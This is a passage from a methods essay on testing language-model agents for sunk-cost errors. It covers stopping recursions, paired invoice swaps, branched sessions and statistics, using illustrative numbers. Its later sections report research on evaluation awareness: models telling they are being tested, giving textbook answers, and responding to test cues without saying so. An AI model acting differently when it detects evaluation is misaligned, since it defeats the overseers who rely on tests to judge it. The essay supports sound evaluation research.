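No published study seems to give one model the same sunk-cost decision both as a vignette and as a task, so the contrast between the two kinds of test rests on different models facing different decisions. Bose's near-zero effects come from gpt-oss-120B, which was not tested in Molinaro and colleagues' fishing game or Xiao and Yu's search task. Bose's prompts also stated the project's prospects, whereas players of the fishing game had to judge prospects for themselves. GPT-5, which held on to its nets for too long, might well abandon Bose's failing projects every time, and gpt-oss-120B might hold on to a net just as long.

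## How to design a test of an agent's decision errors

Published results on sunk cost in language models conflict. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), He and Liu (2025) found little sensitivity to sunk costs, while Chen et al. (2026), in experiments on mental accounting, found effects whose strength and direction varied across models and conditions. The experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell whether the conflict comes from the models or the tests.

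Researchers could get a clearer answer by combining the best parts of the existing experiments. In one such test, a coding agent would work on a repair, receive an invoice for the cost so far, and decide whether to finish. Nobody appears to have run this test, so its numbers are illustrative.

### When another step is worth paying for

The test needs a standard for the right choice. The simple forward-looking rule works only when the agent has one choice left. If the agent can stop after any step, the standard is a *stopping recursion*:

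V(s) = the larger of: the value of stopping now, and −c + the average of V(s′)

The agent's current situation, s, includes what it knows and its remaining budget. The next step costs c and leads to a new situation, s′, which depends on the result. The value of a situation is the value of the better option, either stopping now or paying for one more step. Working backwards from the last possible decision solves the recursion.

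Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, uses this recursion for a small model that can hand a question to a stronger one partway through its answer. Shaikh counts costs instead of gains, so the better option is the cheaper one:

V at step t = the smaller of: γ + (1 − q)L, and κ + the average of V at step t + 1

Handing over to the stronger model carries a penalty γ, and one more step by the small model carries a penalty κ. The stronger model is right with probability q, and a wrong answer carries a loss L. The comparison between handing over and continuing excludes the steps that the small model has already taken.

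The recursion can lead to a different decision from the simple rule. Under the simple rule, the company in the worked example should not pay the remaining 30 for a 20% chance of earning 100. Suppose instead that the company can first pay 10 for a diagnosis that shows for certain whether the project can succeed, then 20 to finish.

- After a good diagnosis, finishing is worth 100 − 20 = 80, so the company should finish.
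- After a bad diagnosis, finishing is worth −20, so it should stop, which is worth 0.
- Before the diagnosis, continuing is worth −10 + (0.2 × 80) + (0.8 × 0) = 6, so it should pay for the diagnosis.

The diagnosis is worth buying because it lets the company avoid the final payment when the project is hopeless, even though it doesn't make success more likely. It lowers the break-even chance of success from 30% to 12.5%. An experimenter who used the simple rule would wrongly mark every decision to continue as an error when the chance of success was between those two figures.

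Shaikh also proves a limit on how much an agent can lose by following the recursion with a poor estimate of its chances. The limit grows as the estimate gets less accurate, so an agent can apply the right rule and still persist too long because it is overconfident. A sunk-cost test has to distinguish this overconfidence from giving weight to past spending.

### Swapping two numbers on an invoice

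The agent starts with 130 credits and two jobs. It completes and closes a small one, then makes about ten tool calls on a difficult repair. A billing tool then returns the invoice. In the high-cost version, the repair has used 80 credits and the closed job 10. In the low-cost version, the repair has used 10 and the closed job 80. In both versions, the agent has spent 90 credits and has 40 left.

The agent can now stop and keep the 40 credits, or spend 10 on a diagnosis and then decide whether to spend another 20 to finish. A working repair earns 100 credits. Under the instructions, only the final credit total counts towards the score, so the agent has no reputation to protect and unspent credits are worth keeping.

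The versions are identical except that two numbers are swapped. If the high-cost agent had made more calls instead, it would have had a longer record, more evidence that the fault was hard and more of its own text to copy. If the repair had simply cost more, the agent would have had either less money left or a larger starting budget, and a larger budget might suggest that the project was important.

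The agent could still take a high price as a sign of quality, as the students who chose the Michigan ski trip may have. The software therefore draws the price of each job at random and tells the agent that it does. The prices it quotes for the diagnosis and the final step are also the same in both versions.

The invoice should come from a tool because a user who writes "we've already put 80 into this" may be hinting that the agent should finish. Such hints can have a large effect. In an experiment on confirmation bias, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, admit to being unsure and ask the agent to check. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Opus 5.

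Credits are easy to control, but much of what a working agent invests is effort. Bogdanov et al. (2026) found a sunk-cost effect for effort in people, who were more likely to continue after a large past effort when the current choice also demanded a lot of effort. A second version of the test could make the agent go through repeated calls that return only "queue full", with most of them assigned at random to either the repair or the closed job. It should include repairs with a lot of work left, since a test with only easy next steps might miss the effect. This version is less tightly controlled because the repeated calls also give the model a pattern to copy.

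### Odds on both sides of break-even

The experimenters generate the faults, so they can set the share that this method can fix. The agent learns the odds from a maintenance record, which might show that the method fixed 20 of 200 earlier faults with the same error message. The reference policy gets the same record and no other information.

| Chance of success | Final credits if the agent stops | Average final credits if it buys the diagnosis and acts on it | Cost of the wrong choice |
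|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| 10% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 15% | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| 20% | 40 | 46 | 6 |

With equal numbers of runs at each level, an agent loses an average of 2 credits per run whether it always stops, always buys the diagnosis, or chooses at random with any probability of stopping. It can do better only by responding to the odds, so a model can't get a good score just by being quick to stop.

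The record could include the odds in half of the runs and only list the earlier faults in the other half, leaving the agent to estimate the odds. If past cost affects the agent's decision only when the agent has to estimate the odds, it is probably distorting the estimate. If the effect is just as large when the odds are given, the agent is probably giving weight to the spending itself.

Experimenters can build matched cases even for open-ended tasks, where nobody knows the odds in advance. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated medical interviews in *CaRT*. They looked for a question and answer that sharply raised another model's chance of a correct diagnosis, then replaced that exchange with one that left the chance below 30%. The two interviews are nearly identical, but the agent should stop asking questions in the original and continue in the altered one. They used these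 pairs for training, because a model trained on ordinary examples may learn to stop when a conversation gets long.

### The agent's own work

The agent should do the repair work itself. Just before the invoice arrives, the software saves the session, makes two copies, gives each copy a different invoice and lets both continue. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) already uses resumed and branched sessions to study how agents adapt when tools become more or less reliable.

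Branching also deals with runs that end early, which were a problem in Xiao and Yu's self-directed condition. A run that ends before the invoice produces no pair, so early endings can't create a difference between the versions. However, the result applies only to runs that reach the invoice.

A prefilled history takes fewer resources, but models can sometimes tell that they didn't write it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted statements that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as saying it liked blockbuster games when it consistently chose indie ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these statements as not its own, depending on where they were planted, and never said this of text it had written. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of planted reasoning.

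Coding records pose a bigger problem for sunk-cost tests, which need a history of work that hasn't succeeded. Wang and colleagues found that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were less likely to claim failed coding runs as their own than successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected nearly every coding run as not its own, including most of the successful runs it had done, so its answers are weak evidence of who did the work.

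Accidental clues can also affect the results. When the evaluation software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added hidden formatting tags. Opus 4.5's replies cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models' replies denied authorship of the messages. Experimenters who use prefilled histories should therefore inspect the raw text sent to the model, not just the transcript on their screen.

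A prefilled version, with a record taken from another run by the same model, would still be useful alongside the branched one. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own generations after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Comparing the two versions would show whether this recognition affects the decision. A third version could describe the same repair, odds and invoice in a single written question, which would supply the missing comparison between what a model says it would do and what it does when facing the same sunk-cost decision.

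### Permission to stop

The test should provide separate tools for stopping and continuing, with equally plain descriptions and in random order. The instructions should state that either choice is acceptable and should not tell the agent to "continue". Otherwise the agent may continue because it is following the prompt or because it sees no proper way to stop.

Experimenters also need to check the software around the agent. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), a second model advises a coding agent on whether to continue. The software passes on advice to abandon the task only if the agent has used 40% of its steps and has also either failed several times in a row or repeatedly made no progress. This safeguard may be sensible, but it makes stopping depend on past effort, so a sunk-cost test that uses this software would partly measure the safeguard.

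### What an error costs

The rate of switching doesn't show how much harm an error does. A better measure adds up what the agent gives up at each decision:

excess cost = sum over decisions of (value of the best action − value of the chosen action)

Both values come from the recursion, so luck doesn't affect the score. An agent that buys the diagnosis at a 10% chance of success gives up 2 credits, even if the repair works. If the diagnosis is bad and the agent pays for the final step anyway, it gives up another 20.

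Suppose a high past cost makes agents 5 percentage points more likely to continue. This increase costs an average of 0.1 credits per run when the chance of success is 10%, but a full credit per run after a bad diagnosis. The second situation is worth testing in a separate set of runs, in which the invoice arrives after the diagnosis has failed.

An average over all four levels of odds would hide the effect. If high past cost raises the rate of continuing by 5 points at every level, the agent's added losses at 5% and 10%, where it should stop, equal its added gains at 15% and 20%, where it should continue. The overall excess cost stays the same even though past spending changes the agent's choices. Researchers should therefore report the cases where stopping is right separately from those where continuing is right.

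Remedies need equally careful testing. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* compares agents on both success rate and cost, counting the adviser's own calls in the cost. It also includes a placebo adviser that gives random advice, with each kind of advice appearing about as often as it did from the real adviser during development. A test of a reminder to ignore past spending could use a similar control, such as an equally long reminder about something irrelevant, because any interruption might make an agent reconsider.

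### Two hundred pairs

Suppose that 200 saved sessions at a 10% chance of success each produce one high-cost and one low-cost ending:

| | Low-cost copy continues | Low-cost copy stops |
|---|---|---|
| **High-cost copy continues** | 48 | 12 |
| **High-cost copy stops** | 2 | 138 |

The high-cost copies continue in 60 cases and the low-cost copies in 50, so the effect is 5 percentage points. The 186 pairs in which both copies made the same choice carry no information about its direction. If past cost had no effect, each of the other 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is:

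p = 2 × (91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 212 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13 or 14 heads in 14 tosses, and doubling covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the researchers ignored the pairing and compared 60 out of 200 with 50 out of 200, they would get a p-value of about 0.26 and probably conclude there was no effect.

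The result is still imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 8.6 points. Even if the true split is 6 to 1, a repeat with 14 changed pairs would give a p-value below 0.05 only about two times in three.

The answers in some pairs will also differ by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements and found that two identical calls gave different answers 4.2% of the time. At that rate, about eight of the 200 pairs would differ even if both copies received the same invoice. These random differences should be about equally common in both directions, so they don't create a false effect, but they make a real one harder to detect. Adding a third copy with the same low-cost invoice would measure this noise directly.

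### Many wordings instead of many runs

The calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent. If they all used one story and one invoice template, the test would show only how the model responds to that story and template. This is a serious limitation because Pagliaro found that most bias scores depend heavily on exact wording.

A test that rewords a question needs a control that repeats the identical prompt, because answers can change even when the wording doesn't. *BiAxisBias* found that 10.5% of answers changed at least once across three wordings of the same question, but 6.25% changed across three identical calls, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could be noise. The amount of detail in the prompt also matters. In the test battery by Knipper and colleagues, more detailed prompts increased resistance to one bias by up to 14.9% and reduced resistance to another by up to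 8.8%.

Suppose the true sunk-cost effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With five wordings, the average effect has a standard error of at least 6 ÷ √5, or 2.7 points, however many times the experimenters run each one. With 20 wordings, that minimum falls to 1.3 points. Twenty wordings with ten saved sessions each therefore give a more precise estimate than five wordings with 40 each, for about the same model fees. The analysis should then compare the 20 average effects, because pairs that share a wording aren't independent.

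*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) follows this principle. It tested seven models with various reasoning budgets, which gave 85 combinations of model and budget for each bias, but it used only five test items per bias. It therefore treats the five item averages as the data when drawing conclusions about a bias in general. Scores for escalation of commitment were opposite to the human direction in all seven models, but five items were too few to establish that this would hold for other items. Framing scores were also reversed, and were consistent enough to pass the same strict test on item averages.

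### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognizes the invoice as a sunk-cost question may give the textbook answer. Wang and colleagues write that frontier models have been documented to be able to tell when they are being tested, and that this ability, called evaluation awareness, directly threatens the validity of tests. In one of their safety evaluations, which planted a history of serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing the planted messages in 88% of cases. They had no comparable misconduct by the model itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own messages.

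Asking the model afterward whether it noticed anything is useful but not enough. In Wang and colleagues' preference experiments, a model's accuracy at identifying planted text was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with how often it resisted that text. Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference without reporting that anything was wrong. A model could likewise respond to signs of a sunk-cost test without mentioning them.

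It helps to use new scenarios, and Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* for generating them, because a well-known test can end up measuring familiarity with the test. The repair should also be part of a longer session with several ordinary decisions, so that the invoice doesn't stand out. Experimenters could add a version that openly names the sunk-cost effect, as Bose did. If naming the effect removes it, the lack of an effect in the unnamed version would be weak evidence of good judgment when the model recognised the test. A sunk-cost effect in the unnamed version is harder to dismiss, although a model may sometimes act out the bias the experimenters seem to expect.

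Even ordinary conversation can change a bias score. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested nine biases from Malberg's battery with a neutral user message placed before the decision. The average size of the bias score rose in seven of the eight models, including from 0.35 to 0.44 in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell from 0.39 to 0.29 in the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the neutral message with one that expressed a bias lowered the score in most models.

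These models are old, and sunk cost was not among the nine biases tested. The measure also ignores the direction of each score, so answers that became more erratic would look more biased. Still, the study is a good reason to run the repair test after several kinds of ordinary conversation. Branching keeps the earlier messages identical within each pair, but it can't show whether the effect would also occur after a different opening.

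### Comparing the test with deployment logs

An effect in a sandbox matters little if deployed agents rarely face the same choice. A tester can use logs to count how often they do. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, 2,000 of these reach a failed diagnosis, and in 5% of those 2,000, high past spending leads the agent to buy a useless final step for $20. The error costs the company $2,000 a month. If the agents never see what they have spent, this error may not arise.

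Logs are much worse evidence of why an agent continued. Runs that have already spent more are often closer to completion, so a correlation between past cost and persistence does not establish a sunk-cost error. Researchers can look for accidents that raised the cost without changing the chance of success, such as a billing error or a network fault that forced the agent to repeat a paid call. If agents persist longer after these accidents than in other runs with the same work and budget remaining, that is evidence of a sunk-cost error.

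It is also hard to tell from a log whether stopping was right, because the log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had continued. Researchers could restore a sample of stopped runs in a sandbox and continue each one many times. If 6 of 50 continuations succeed, the estimated chance of success is 12%, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. This estimate is too imprecise to judge a close decision, but it would identify obvious mistakes. It also applies only to the agent tested, and a better agent might have had a reason to continue from the same point.

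The strongest test would combine the two approaches by restoring a real session at the moment of decision, changing only the sunk cost shown to the agent, and comparing the outcomes. This requires a working copy of the agent's files and tools, and permission to use the customer's data.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of written questions | Whether mentioning a past cost changes the stated answer | What the model does during real work | Very low: two short replies per pair |
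| Prefilled history | Whether a particular record changes the next action | Whether the agent's own work has the same effect | Low: no need to run the earlier work |
| Branched session | Whether past cost alone changes a decision after real work | How often deployed agents face that decision | Moderate: one full run and two endings per pair |
| Planted barrier | How long agents continue after they have enough evidence to stop | Whether past effort is the reason | High: a full run for every observation |
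| Long simulation with fixed shocks | What poor decisions cost over many rounds | Which error caused the loss, unless only one feature varies | High: long runs and a program for the reference policy |
| Deployment logs | How often agents persist too long, and roughly what it costs | The cause, unless an accident changed only the past cost | Low in model fees, high in staff time |
| Branched deployment session | Whether the effect occurs in real tasks | How people outside the sandbox would have responded | Very high: rebuilt environments and access to private data |
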